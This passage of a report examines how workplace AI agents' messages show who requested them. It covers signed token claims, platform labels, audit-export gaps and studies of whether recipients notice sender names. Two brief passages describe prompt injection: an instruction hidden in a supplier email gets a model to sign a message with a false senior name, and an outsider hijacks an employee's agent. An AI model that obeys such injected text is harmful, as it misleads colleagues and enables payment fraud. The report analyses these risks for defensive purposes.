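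Academic proposals address parts of the same problem. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for controlling agents as they run, includes tree-shaped records designed to keep attribution intact when agents divide up a task. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose binding each agent's actions to an accountable person. They argue that no existing framework does this while also separating humans from agents and tying an agent's identity to its model and behaviour.

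### Who writes the label

Even if a token contains the right names, Lee can't see them until a system displays them on screen. The model can do this by typing "Requested by Marta" in its message. The messaging system can also do it with a platform label, an attribution it writes from verified data, outside the model's text. Lee has very different grounds for believing each one, even if the wording is identical.

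Microsoft's *Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams* is an April 2026 design proposal connected with Entrabot, a research agent that talks to people through the chat program Teams. It describes agents that post with a user's own token. Teams displays their messages exactly as if the user had typed them, so every Microsoft team that had released such an agent added a tag such as "[EntraBot]" to the start of the text. The proposal rejects these tags because they are "forgeable" and have "no enforcement weight".

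Anyone who can write a message can forge the tag, because it is part of the message body. An employee could put "[EntraBot]" in front of an instruction and later blame the agent. An agent's software could also omit the tag, and its message would then pass for a person's. If the tag is the only sign of an agent, an administrator can't write a dependable rule for messages from agents.

A line that reads "Requested by Marta" has the same weakness. The model might take the name from an old part of the thread, as Junior's did. Or someone might hide an instruction in a supplier's email for the model to finish with "Requested by Priya, Head of Sales", because Lee would take a request from Priya more seriously. Lee would see ordinary message text in both cases.

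A developer can improve on this by having conventional software add the line naming the invoker after the model finishes writing. The software can take the name from the session record, which keeps the model from getting it wrong and makes an attempt to inject a false name less likely to succeed. But if the line still appears in the message body, Lee can't tell it from one that the model or a colleague typed.

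Under Microsoft's proposal, when an agent requests a token for a user, Microsoft's login system, Entra, would add signed claims to the token. These would mark the token as belonging to an agent, give the session its own identifier, and record the user responsible and the application running the agent. The agent's software could not invent, remove or alter the claims.

Teams would read the marker as the message was sent and add a bot icon or an "AI" badge. It would also show the agent as a separate participant, with a name such as "Maya's helper". In a one-to-one chat, Maya would see the agent's messages on the left, like another person's, instead of on the right with her own. The session identifier would go into the audit log so investigators could separate what Maya did from what her agent did.

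According to the proposal, the two halves of this plan are independent. Audit logs would improve as soon as Entra issued the new claims, but users would see no difference until Teams changed its display. Microsoft has since marked the document as historical and kept it for its reasoning, which applies to any messaging system.

The proposal overstates what signatures prove in one place. Maya can set limits at the start of a session, such as "read-only", and the agent's software translates them into claims. The proposal argues that the software "cannot lie about what Maya declared" because Entra issues the claims. But if Entra signs whatever translation it receives, even a bad translation would get a valid signature, which proves only that Entra issued the claim. An invoker's name would have the same problem unless Entra took it from Maya's login rather than from a field the agent's software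 had filled in.

Platform labels can also be wrong without forgery. Atlassian's *Unacknowledge an alert by pressing the Slack button* reports a bug in Opsgenie, a tool that alerts staff to technical faults. When someone used a Slack button to withdraw their acknowledgement of an alert, the notification showed "System" instead of the person's username. No language model was involved, and a button press should be about the easiest action to attribute. A platform label makes deception harder, but someone still has to test that it shows the right name.

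### Conditions for a trustworthy label

Lee can rely on the label only if the name comes from a verified source. It should come from the account that made the request, matched by permanent ID rather than display name. Many companies would have to change their credentials or keep a separate record to do this, because an API key shared by several employees doesn't show which of them made a request. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys.

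The software must refresh the name for each request by looking up the sender whenever someone writes in a thread. It should never use a token obtained for one person to carry out another person's request. A company can easily test this by having two employees make requests in the same thread a minute apart and checking the labels on both results, a test Junior would have failed.

The label should come from the session record or the token, and the model must not be able to edit it. The model can still see the invoker's name, which it may need to write a sensible message. The platform also needs to show the label in a part of the screen that message text can't reach. Otherwise a model or a person could imitate the label with bold type and a line break. With the label kept separate, if the message text named Priya as the invoker but the label showed Marta, Lee would at least see the contradiction.

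The label should stay with the message when it moves to another system. In *email notifications on Updates made 'on behalf of'*, a post on Adobe's user forum, JROatGeisinger (2025) describes a failure that didn't involve AI. A project manager would post updates while logged in as a colleague, and the application correctly showed the manager's name "on behalf of" the colleague's. The email alert left out the manager, so anyone who read only the email would think the colleague had made the request. An email copy of a correctly labelled chat message could mislead Lee in the same way.

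Forwarding can also replace one name with another. OpenJDK's *Mail content for a PR comment attributes a quote* concerns a conventional bot that copies GitHub comments to a programming project's mailing lists. In June 2024, the bot sent an email that credited a quoted comment to the wrong contributor. Platforms can reduce such errors by passing the label along as structured data and linking to the original message. They can't do much about a screenshot or a pasted sentence, so anyone who receives a bank change that way would have to check the original to see who asked for it.

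The label also has to be accurate when no single person made the request. The "sub" claim holds one subject, so it fits poorly when Marta, Dan and Priya make a request together. Keycard suggests choosing the identity for each task, so that a nightly job runs as the agent while a person's request runs with that person's permissions. Software that always requires a human name will have to pick one, perhaps the first person in the thread or the administrator who installed the agent. It would be better to list several people, or to show that a scheduled task ran without a new request. Placeholders such as "System" and "Assist" are as ambiguous as a missing name.

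## What workplace agents showed recipients in 2026

By December 2026, some workplace agents named the person behind a message, but only in certain places. When Claude Tag posted in a Slack channel other than the one where someone made the request, a line under the message named a person. GitHub credited people for the code its Copilot agent wrote for them. Dust, a company whose customers build their own agents, sent Slack messages from the user's account with a footer naming the agent. But in most other connected tools, Claude Tag's work appeared under a service account, with no person's name.

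### Claude Tag in the original thread

Claude Tag has its own accounts in shared channels because it may work after the requester has logged off or take instructions from several people. Its permissions therefore belong to the channel rather than to the requester. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with no access to a code repository can have Claude read it if the channel has access, so the requester's name on a result wouldn't show that they could have seen the underlying data.

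Readers of the thread where the work began can usually see who asked for it. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, Jordan asks in a 19-member channel what is still open before a launch. Sam then replies in the thread to ask for vendor quotes as well, and Claude's final summary covers both requests. Any member of the channel can see who made each request.

The summary names neither person. According to Anthropic, the footer under each reply names the AI model that handled it. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, the agent's display name could also include the task, as in "Claude [reviewing the launch checklist]", while "Claude" alone marked replies from its general presence in the channel, including unprompted ones. These names helped readers tell a task from an unprompted remark but did not show whose task it was.

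The thread is less reliable once someone deletes a message. If Sam deleted his reply after Claude had read it, the summary would stay in the channel, and later readers would see vendor quotes in it but not who had asked for them. Anthropic would still have Sam's words in its transcript of the session. In July, each finished task also came with a link to a full record of the work that anyone in the channel could open. A later version of the same page doesn't mention that link.

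### When Claude Tag posts somewhere else

When Claude Tag posts in another channel, its message includes a line naming the agent, the person who made the request and the channel where it began, with a link back to the thread. Anthropic gives the example "Sent by Claude in #team-eng on behalf of @jordan".

The line can still name the wrong person, because it names whoever last addressed Claude in the thread. If Marta asks for the Norwood post and Dan asks "how's it going?" before it appears, the line would name Dan, who didn't request it. Lee could discover the mistake by following the link, unless #sales were a private channel Lee hadn't joined.

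If the request came from a direct message, the line reads "Sent by Claude, approved by @jordan". Lee learns more from this than from "on behalf of", because Jordan had to approve the post before it went out, but Lee can't read the conversation that led to it.

Claude Tag can post this way only in public channels it has joined in the same Slack workspace, and never in channels shared with another company. Replies under the post don't reach the session that produced it, so Lee would have to go to the original thread to question the task.

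Users can also move a whole conversation with the "!fork" command. Claude then starts a new thread, in the same channel or another one, with a message that links to the old thread and includes the user's prompt. Lee would see the wording of the request, which the "on behalf of" line doesn't include. Anthropic allows forks only from threads in public channels because a fork can carry the conversation to a different audience.

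Routines post in the channel they belong to, and any member can ask Claude to list, edit or disable them. The organisation's owners can look up who created each one, but that person may not be the invoker, because a colleague could have given the routine new instructions since. A routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation but stops if the creator is removed from the channel. Tom's weekly list of supplier changes could therefore keep arriving after he left the company, unless someone had removed him from the channel.

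### Pull requests and direct messages

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that others can review before it takes effect. Claude Tag opens pull requests under the name of the Claude GitHub App, and those that begin in a Slack channel link back to the thread. A reviewer at the same company can follow the link to see who asked, but if the project is public, a volunteer reviewer can't open the company's Slack and sees only the app's name.

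Other connected tools show only the agent's service account, so a colleague who opens a customer record can see that Claude changed it but not who asked for the change.

In one-to-one direct messages, by contrast, the session runs on the user's own Claude account and connected tools, so most of its results appear under the user's name. This used to include pull requests. According to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation, a pull request opened from a direct message listed the user as its author.

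The December version credits the Claude GitHub App instead, although the session can still reach only the repositories connected to the user's account. Anthropic made the agent's role visible to reviewers but removed the user's name from the author field. A link back to the request wouldn't make up for the missing name, because reviewers can't open someone else's direct messages.

In July, Anthropic also offered Claude Code in Slack, which could look identical to Claude Tag but opened pull requests under the requester's own account. People at two companies could therefore type the same request to "@Claude" and get pull requests under different names.

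Anthropic has since also let users bring their own accounts into shared channels. If Marta asks Claude in a channel to find a free slot in her calendar, she gets a private prompt to refuse access, allow it, or allow it and review every result before it appears. Anthropic records the work under her name. Everyone in the channel can read the result, but only Marta can open the detailed session.

If Dan then makes a request in the same thread, it runs on the channel's access and never on Marta's accounts. Routines can't use her accounts either. A single thread can therefore contain some work recorded under Marta's name and some under a service account.

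### What Claude Tag's administrators could find out

When Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026, its *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) promised administrators a log of everything Claude had done, "along with who requested each task". By July, its *Review what Claude Tag has done* acknowledged that no such log of individual actions existed, and the December version repeats this.

Administrators did have a partial record, which Pluto Security tested in July. Pluto sells security software for workplace AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but it ran its tests in a live workspace and described them in detail. In one test, it asked Claude to contact a web address that no rule allowed. Claude Tag blocked the request, and the network activity export contained one matching entry, with the Slack user, channel and thread.

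The researchers then had Claude create a GitHub issue, which is a public or internal problem report. The export for that hour and the surrounding hours had no record of it. A routine that posted through MCP left no entry either. An administrator using only this export could have identified who asked for a failed web request but not who asked for a successful change on GitHub.

Anthropic had already disclosed the main gap on its July page, which stated that the export left out MCP traffic and traffic from Git, the system GitHub uses to track changes to code. Pluto found a routine's schedule and prompt in the administrators' list, but not its creator. Anthropic says the creator's name appears in a separate details window, which Pluto may not have opened.

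The export still had gaps in December. Anthropic calls it "best effort" and warns that a missing entry doesn't prove that Claude made no request. GitHub requests go through a separate proxy from other outbound traffic, so they are probably still missing from the export.

However, Anthropic has added session transcripts to its list of places to check. Reviewers at companies on its Enterprise plan can retrieve them with software through the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the transcripts contain users' prompts, the agent's responses, and its tool calls with their results. A transcript of Pluto's GitHub test should therefore include the call that created the issue. Companies on the Team plan can't retrieve transcripts this way and must work back from the Slack thread or the other tool's log.

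### GitHub Copilot names the requester as co-author

GitHub's Copilot agent saves code in commits, which are recorded sets of changes. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Anyone who copies the project with its history also gets these names.

In March 2026, GitHub added a permanent link from each of these commits to the agent's session logs. A reviewer who doesn't understand why Copilot changed a payment function can read the logs, and knows whom to ask if they don't explain the change.

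"Co-author" normally means someone who helped write the code, so it is an awkward term for a requester who may have typed one sentence and read none of the result. Listing Copilot as the author does fit the email standard's definition of "author."

On 18 June, GitHub extended the credit to pull requests. A search by author now returns the pull requests a person opened and those Copilot opened at that person's direction. Users previously needed several searches or a complicated query to find them all. GitHub's new dashboard also lists the author as "username with Copilot", not Copilot alone. The search change applied first to the website and mobile app, with the programming interfaces to follow on 16 July (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026).

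The combined search helps people find everything someone is responsible for, but anyone studying what that person wrote unaided now has to separate the two kinds of pull request.

On the same day, GitHub changed its automatically generated release notes, which list what is new in a version of a program. Readers of these notes may have no access to the team's chat or logs. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) shows an entry that used to end "by @copilot" and now ends "by @monalisa with @copilot". GitHub presents this as recognition for developers, but it also shows readers who triggered the agent's work.

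### Slack messages from a user's account

Slack runs an MCP server that lets outside assistants, such as Claude and Perplexity, read channels and send messages. Slack says these assistants act "on your behalf". Each must use a registered Slack app with a fixed ID, so that administrators can approve it and Slack can link its requests to the app for logging, rate limits and access control. These uses of the ID don't by themselves show a recipient that an assistant sent the message.

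Dust's Slack tools also work through the user's account, and Dust warns users that everything an agent does "appears as if you did it yourself". By default, though, each message ends with the footer "Sent via [agent's name] on Dust". If Marta had used such an agent, Lee would see her name at the top of the message and the agent's name at the bottom.

An agent can omit the footer only if an administrator allows it, and Dust instructs its agents to omit it only when someone explicitly asks. Once an administrator allows this, Lee can't treat a missing footer as proof that Marta wrote the message herself.

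Dust also offers a Slack Bot tool, which posts from Dust's own app. The app's name is always visible and the footer can add the agent's name, but neither identifies the person who asked. If a company switched to the bot to make the agent's role clearer, Lee could stop seeing Marta's name.

A scheduled message can arrive under someone's name long after they decided to send it. A Dust agent can schedule a message from the user's account up to 120 days ahead. The message won't appear in Slack's list of scheduled messages, so Marta would have to ask the agent what was pending. Lee could receive a request in March under Marta's name that she had scheduled in December and forgotten.

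### The displays compared

The table's last column covers what neither the recipient's screen nor the administrators' records establish.

| The agent's work | What a recipient sees | What only administrators see | What nobody is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag reply in the original thread | The request, later instructions and who wrote them | Session transcript, on the Enterprise plan | A complete list of tasks and requesters |
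| Claude Tag post in another channel | The last person to address Claude, and a link to the thread | Session transcript, on the Enterprise plan | Whether the named person read the wording first |
| Claude Tag routine | A post from the Claude app; channel members can list its routines | Who created the routine | Whether its creator still wants it |
| Claude Tag pull request from a channel | The Claude GitHub App, and a link to the thread | Session transcript, on the Enterprise plan | Whether the requester read the code |
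| Copilot commit | Copilot as author, the requester as co-author, and a link to the session logs | Audit-log entry for the person who started the event | How much of the code the requester read |
| Dust message from a user's account | The user's name and, by default, the agent's | Whether agents may omit the footer | Whether the user read the wording first |

People outside the company would often see less than the table suggests, because most of these names and links require access to its Slack. Suppose the company connected a mail system to Claude Tag, and Marta asked the agent in a channel to email Norwood. Under Anthropic's rules for connected tools, the email would come from the service account, and Norwood would see Marta's name only if the model included it. If she asked in a direct message instead, the email would come from her own account, and Norwood might not realise that an agent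 had sent it.

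## Does knowing who asked help a recipient judge the message?

Lee has until 5 pm to decide what to do about Norwood's bank details. The argument for adding "Requested by Marta, Sales" to the message is that Lee would decide better with that line than without it. It rests on four premises:

1. The invoker's role, knowledge and motives bear on whether the message is sound.
2. The recipient doesn't already have this information.
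3. The label supplies it reliably.
4. The recipient notices the label and uses it.

### When it matters who asked

A thief's account number looks much like a supplier's, so Lee can check almost nothing in the text of a bank-detail request and has to judge partly by who is asking. Procurement staff deal with suppliers and would normally hear about a new bank, but sales staff usually wouldn't. Marta's role therefore counts against the request, although there may be an innocent explanation, such as Dan asking her to pass on a letter.

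The label shows Marta's role. Lee can only guess what she knows, and will learn nothing about her motives unless Lee already knows her. A stranger at Norwood would learn even less from "Marta, Sales", because people outside the company don't know who normally handles its bank changes.

Other messages can be judged without knowing who asked. If Office Agent reports that an invoice total is £90 too high, Lee can add up the lines. Many messages fall in between. Suppose the agent posts a summary of complaints about Norwood, and every complaint in it is accurate. Lee would still read the summary differently if the person who requested it wanted to replace Norwood, because that person chose what the agent should summarize.

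Lee may also already know enough about who asked. If only procurement staff could use Office Agent, Lee could tell the department from its name. Lee lacks this information when a whole company shares one agent and the request was made somewhere Lee can't see.

Researchers have described this gap but tested few remedies. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but came to involve other people. Recipients and others who communicated with the user through the assistant were among the groups most often involved. One recurring problem was that people were unsure which person to associate with an agent's decision. The review lists 118 risks of all kinds, but the studies had implemented or tested responses to only 32.

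### A thousand requests

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a name could help. Suppose Office Agent sends accounts 1,000 requests to change bank details, of which 20 are improper, meaning Lee ought to refuse them. Procurement staff trigger 95% of the proper requests but only 30% of the improper ones.

| Name on the request | Proper requests | Improper requests | Chance that a request is improper |
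|---|---|---|---|
| No name shown | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Someone in procurement | 931 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Anyone else | 49 | 14 | 22% |

The last row shows how a name can change Lee's estimate. People outside procurement trigger 70% of improper requests and 5% of proper ones, so a name like Marta's is 14 times as common among the improper ones. Before Lee sees a name, the odds that the request is improper are 20 to 980. After he sees Marta's, the first number is multiplied by 14, which gives 280 to 980, or 2 to 7, a 22% chance.

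Lee should therefore check a request that has Marta's name on it, but shouldn't accuse her, because about four in five such requests are fine. Knowing who asked mainly helps Lee decide which requests to check. If Lee has time for only 63, checking the 63 with names from outside procurement would catch 14 of the 20 improper ones, while checking 63 at random would catch one or two.

This benefit depends on people in the company having distinct jobs. If procurement staff triggered 95% of the improper requests too, the risk would be 2% whatever name Lee saw. A name is most informative when only a few people normally make a particular kind of request and the recipient knows who they are, which an accounts clerk in their first week may not.

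### When the name is wrong

The table assumes that every name is correct. Suppose instead that people behind improper requests could always make them show a procurement name, by forging the label or using a colleague's account. Procurement names would then appear on 951 requests, 20 of them improper, so the risk for those requests would be 2.1%, slightly higher than with no name. The 49 requests with other names would all be proper. If Lee kept checking those and trusting the rest, Lee would waste time and catch no misuse.

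Partial success would also make the label less informative. If half of the 14 improper requests from outside procurement carried a procurement name, the risk would rise to 1.4% for procurement names and fall to 12.5% for other names.

An outsider who takes over an employee's agent through prompt injection may not need to forge anything, because the platform would still correctly name that employee. Someone trying to redirect payments meant for a supplier has good reason to target the employees who deal with suppliers, so the most dangerous requests would tend to carry the names that recipients find most reassuring.

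Honest mistakes waste Lee's time, whereas deliberate deception lets improper requests through. Suppose 5% of procurement's proper requests showed the name of someone outside procurement, perhaps because a colleague was the last to write in the thread. Lee would then have to check 110 requests with names from outside procurement, instead of 63, to catch the same 14 improper ones.

### Whether people notice a name

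Lee also has to read the name and act on it. If Lee did so for only one request in ten, the label would help Lee catch one or two improper requests instead of 14.

Web browsers provide the largest test of whether people use this kind of information. A company can buy an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which ties its website to a legal entity. In early 2019, most major browsers showed that entity's name beside the web address. A fake site was not supposed to be able to get a certificate in the real company's name, so its visitors might notice that the name was missing.

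In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested this in Google's Chrome browser. For two weeks, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users, and the researchers compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group included millions of copies of the browser.

The two groups behaved almost identically on sites with EV certificates. People submitted forms on 43.49% of page visits without the name and 43.45% with it. When Chrome offered to fill in saved card details, they accepted 55.9% of the time without the name and 55.5% with it. The groups were about equally likely to leave the page. The clearest difference was in how often people opened the panel of site information behind the name, which happened on 0.25% of page loads when the name was visible and 0.02% when it wasn't. Those who could see the name may have clicked it by accident or out of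 curiosity.

These sites were genuine, so the experiment tested how people react to a missing name, not a wrong one. To test wrong information, the researchers showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some versions had a country code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil beside the company's name. No more than 8% of people in any group noticed anything odd about the code, and one person who noticed the Mexican code still decided that the page "seems legit". The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt logging in.

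More prominent formatting made no significant difference either. In another survey, researchers showed more than 1,000 people a Google login page with a suspicious web address and tried several ways of drawing attention to the part of the address that mattered. All these surveys asked people how comfortable they felt logging in, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Warnings about an email's sender have worked somewhat better. Hu and Wang, in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, found that nine of 35 email providers put a visual warning on messages whose sender they couldn't verify. The researchers also sent forged emails to 488 people to test such a warning. *Re-examining Email Spoofing in the Context of Spear Phishing* reports that, among people who opened the email, the warning reduced the click rate from 48.9% to 37.2%.

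An invoker label is more like the EV name than the email warning. It appears on every message, and nearly all of them are fine, so recipients have little reason to keep reading it. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings, such as a full page that interrupts the user, over passive signs that everything is in order. A messaging system could apply this by highlighting only unusual requesters, with a line such as "Requested by Marta, Sales. Bank changes usually come from procurement." In the invented example, Lee would see that warning on 63 of the 1,000 requests.

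Noticing the sender helps only if the recipient can tell whether it is the right one. Zheng and Becker (2022), in *Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection*, showed some participants only the sender and other header details, with no message text to distract them. These participants were worse at detecting phishing than those who saw more of the email. For most of the phishing emails, fewer than 30% of participants recognised them as phishing, whichever part they saw.

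Lee has some advantages over the people in these studies. A colleague's name is easier to interpret than a company's legal name, which may not match its brand. The certificate for the finance website Mint, for example, named Intuit Inc. Checking bank changes is also part of Lee's job, whereas most people visiting a website just want to log in. Lee would probably use a name more often than Chrome's users did, but these studies can't show how much more.

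### Experiments with agents

A few recent experiments come closer to Lee's situation. In one, Guo, Xu and colleagues (*It's My Agent, Not Me*, 2025) asked 169 people about messages that shared private information. They told some participants that the sender had written the message, and others that the sender's personal AI agent had shared the information automatically. Each participant took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person whose information was shared.

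Each participant judged nine versions of a message in each of ten scenarios. The versions varied in how detailed they were and how clearly they identified the person concerned. When an agent sent the message, people were less willing to accept identifying details, but recipients became more willing to accept detailed messages about someone else as long as the messages didn't identify that person.

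Knowing that an agent sent a message for someone can therefore change how recipients react to it. But Guo and colleagues measured whether people found a disclosure acceptable, not whether they believed the message or would act on it. The sender was also known in both conditions, so the experiment can't show what effect the sender's name had.

Even if Lee reads Marta's name, Lee may give it little weight. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human and an AI system involved in a hack, where either the human instructed the AI or the AI instructed the human. When the AI had a medium level of agency, participants put more blame on whichever one carried out the hack. If Lee thinks the same way, "Requested by Marta" may seem less important than the fact that Office Agent sent the message.

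None of these experiments compared the same agent message with and without the invoker's name. A company could run that test on its own accounts staff by giving them realistic requests, showing the names on a random half, and counting both the improper requests they approve and the proper ones they refuse. Only a few requests should be improper, because people who expect fraud look harder for it.

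### A senior name on a bad request

A name could also make Lee less careful. If the label reads "Requested by Helen, Finance Director", and Lee ultimately reports to her, Lee may not want to question a request that might have raised questions coming from an anonymous Office Agent. Helen's seniority makes checking more awkward, but it isn't evidence that the bank details are right.

In the invented example, the label would still help if this happened occasionally. Suppose directors triggered four of the 14 improper requests from outside procurement, and Lee approved all four without checking. Lee would catch the other ten by checking the rest, while random checks would catch only one or two. Directors may be able to request larger payments, though, so those four could cost more than the ten Lee caught would have.

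If the company already requires Lee to verify every bank change, however, perfect checks would catch all 20 improper requests without names. Adding names could then only make detection worse, by tempting Lee to skip the check for a director or someone in procurement. If Lee stopped checking procurement's requests, six improper ones would get through. A company can avoid this with a rule that a name may be a reason to add checks but never to skip a required one. Under that rule, the name would mainly help Lee see whom to ask for confirmation.

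Removing the label wouldn't stop people from using Helen's authority, because they could still put her name in the message text. A label showing Marta would at least give Lee a reason to ask whether Helen knew about the request. The label is useful against people who use a senior person's name without that person's knowledge, but it may backfire when the senior person did make a bad request. The studies of browser and email indicators didn't test how people respond to their own boss's name, so it is unclear how often the label would backfire.

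### Marking Marta down for using AI

Lee might also distrust the message simply because Marta used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that people consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

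Trust still fell when the researchers told people that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate also trusted AI users less, though they reacted less strongly. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann traced the effect to impressions that the person was departing from normal practice, was less committed to the job, and was less authentic.

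Colleagues may also think less of AI users' abilities. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, a colleague or nobody, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). In another, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily.

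Two findings suggest the penalty would be smaller in Lee's case. The raters had never met the employees they judged, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who already work together. In the fourth experiment, the penalty disappeared for digital work that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, and participants rated AI users as slightly better suited to it. Passing on a supplier's new bank details is closer to that kind of work than to handwriting notes, one of the manual tasks in the experiment.

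AI involvement also makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, which isn't always bad for the sender. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) showed 119 people an apology or a message blaming the reader. Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to write it, then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 meant the message gave no evidence about the sender's warmth.

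The apology scored 0.75 and the blaming message 0.39. When a note said that AI had helped write them, both scored 0.50, although the change for the blaming message could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, with 280 people, AI help made senders seem less warm when they apologised or gave thanks, but not when they bragged or blamed others. It also made senders seem less competent overall.

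Lee should likewise infer little about Marta's mood or motives from an abrupt "by 5 pm" in an agent's message, because the model may have written it. Her role is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on who chose the words.

The label's effect also depends on what Lee would see without it. The name Office Agent already shows that AI was used, so adding "Requested by Marta" mostly gives Lee someone to blame for using it. If the agent had been impersonating Marta, adding the agent's name would reveal the AI and could make Lee trust her less.

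Hiding the AI would put more of that trust at risk. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost even more trust when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long and colleagues also found that trust in the source of public health messages was substantially damaged when its use of AI came out afterwards. A platform label that everyone expects on every agent message is closer to mandatory disclosure than to exposure. It would feel more like exposure if Marta had presented the agent's words as her own and the platform then added a badge.

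If Lee became a little more suspicious of every agent message, Marta's request would still look riskier than one from procurement, so an equal loss of trust wouldn't change which requests Lee should check first. An uneven loss is a bigger problem. In the working paper *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical computer code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. They rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

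Lee might therefore check Marta's request because she has a woman's name, or trust a man's request that needed checking. A company testing invoker labels could look for this bias by putting women's and men's names on identical requests.

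## Does a named person give the recipient someone to contact?

If Marta's name makes Lee doubt the request, Lee can ask her whether she made it and where the new bank details came from. With only the name "Office Agent", Lee has no person to ask. Lee could reply to the agent, but the reply may not reach the session that sent the message, and if the model acted on a forged email, it may just repeat what the email said.

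### What a useful contact needs

A contact is useful to Lee under four conditions:

1. Lee can reach the person before the message does any harm.
2. The person knows about the task, or can quickly find out what the agent did.
3. The person can stop the agent or correct what it has done.
4. The person is willing to answer.

Marta is easy to reach if she is at work. Lee should look up her number in the staff directory rather than use one from the message, because a fraudster can supply a phone number as easily as an account number. Calling is also safer than writing to her chat account, which someone else may have taken over. A clerk at Norwood would find her harder to reach, because an outsider who sees only "Marta, Sales" can do little more than call the switchboard.

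Marta knows what she typed but may not know what the agent did next. If a forged email took over the agent while it was summarising her inbox, she might first hear about the message when Lee calls. Her answer would still be very useful, because "I only asked it for a summary" would be enough to make Lee leave the bank details alone.

A "yes" from Marta would settle less, because it would show that she made the request but not that the new account belongs to Norwood. She may have got the details from Dan, who got them from a letter that could be forged. Lee would still have to call Norwood on a number that the accounts department already had on file.

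The named person can usually cancel their own task and ask the agent to post a correction, but only the IT department can cut off the agent's access to accounts. Neither can recall a payment that has already gone to a thief.

Most people will answer a colleague's question about a request they made, if only because they want the job done. Someone misusing the agent may also reply, but dishonestly.

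The alternatives to Marta have different weaknesses. The vendor here is the company that supplies the agent or the model it runs on.

| Contact | Can Lee reach them? | Do they know about the task? | Can they stop or correct the agent? | Will they answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoker (Marta) | Yes, if she is at work | She knows what she asked for | Her own task only | Usually, if she is honest |
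| Owner (IT department) | Yes, through its service desk | Only after checking the records | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not by 5 pm |
| Team address (sales) | Yes, even if Marta is away | Perhaps, if a colleague saw her request | Perhaps, if the team shares the thread | Only if someone has the job of answering |
| Vendor | Through customer support | Rarely | It can suspend the service, but can't correct Norwood's record | It may refer Lee back to the IT department |

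Marta is therefore the best contact if Lee wants the request explained, but the IT department is better placed to make the agent stop.

### Older rules for automated programs

Under earlier rules, automated software was generally supposed to identify its operator. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) is the standard for how programs request pages from websites. It includes an optional "From" field, separate from the one in email, for the address of the human who controls the program. Robots such as search-engine crawlers should fill it in so that a website's staff can contact the person responsible if a robot sends too many requests or invalid ones. The standard also advises websites not to use the field for authentication.

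English Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot to edit under its own account, and the account's page must identify the operator, who remains responsible for the bot's edits. An editor with a complaint therefore knows whom to contact, and the operator must answer questions about the bot promptly and politely. Administrators can block a bot that misbehaves, whether or not its operator replies.

The operator of a crawler or a Wikipedia bot has usually also decided what the program should do. With a shared agent, different people have these roles. The IT administrator who keeps Office Agent running has probably never heard of Norwood, so copying the older rules exactly would give Lee a contact who can stop the agent but cannot explain the message.

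Publishing a contact also doesn't guarantee a response. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations about security problems on their networks, then monitored the affected systems for fixes. They sent some notices to each network's contacts in WHOIS, a public directory of who runs which parts of the internet, and others to national computer emergency response teams, which could pass them on.

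Detailed notices sent directly to a network's own contacts worked best. But most of those contacts took no action, those who acted often fixed only part of the problem, and repeat notices didn't help. This favours naming someone close to the problem over a central office, though it also suggests many named contacts will do nothing. Marta would probably respond more often than they did, because Lee is a colleague asking about something she wants done, whereas the network contacts heard from strangers about extra work.

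### Few published accounts describe a way to object

Public documents about AI agents seldom describe an equivalent of Wikipedia's arrangement. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 documents released since 2020, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, a coder recorded whether certain functions were clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent. A route to challenge an action counted as clearly present only if a person could use it to obtain a review or remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review did not qualify.

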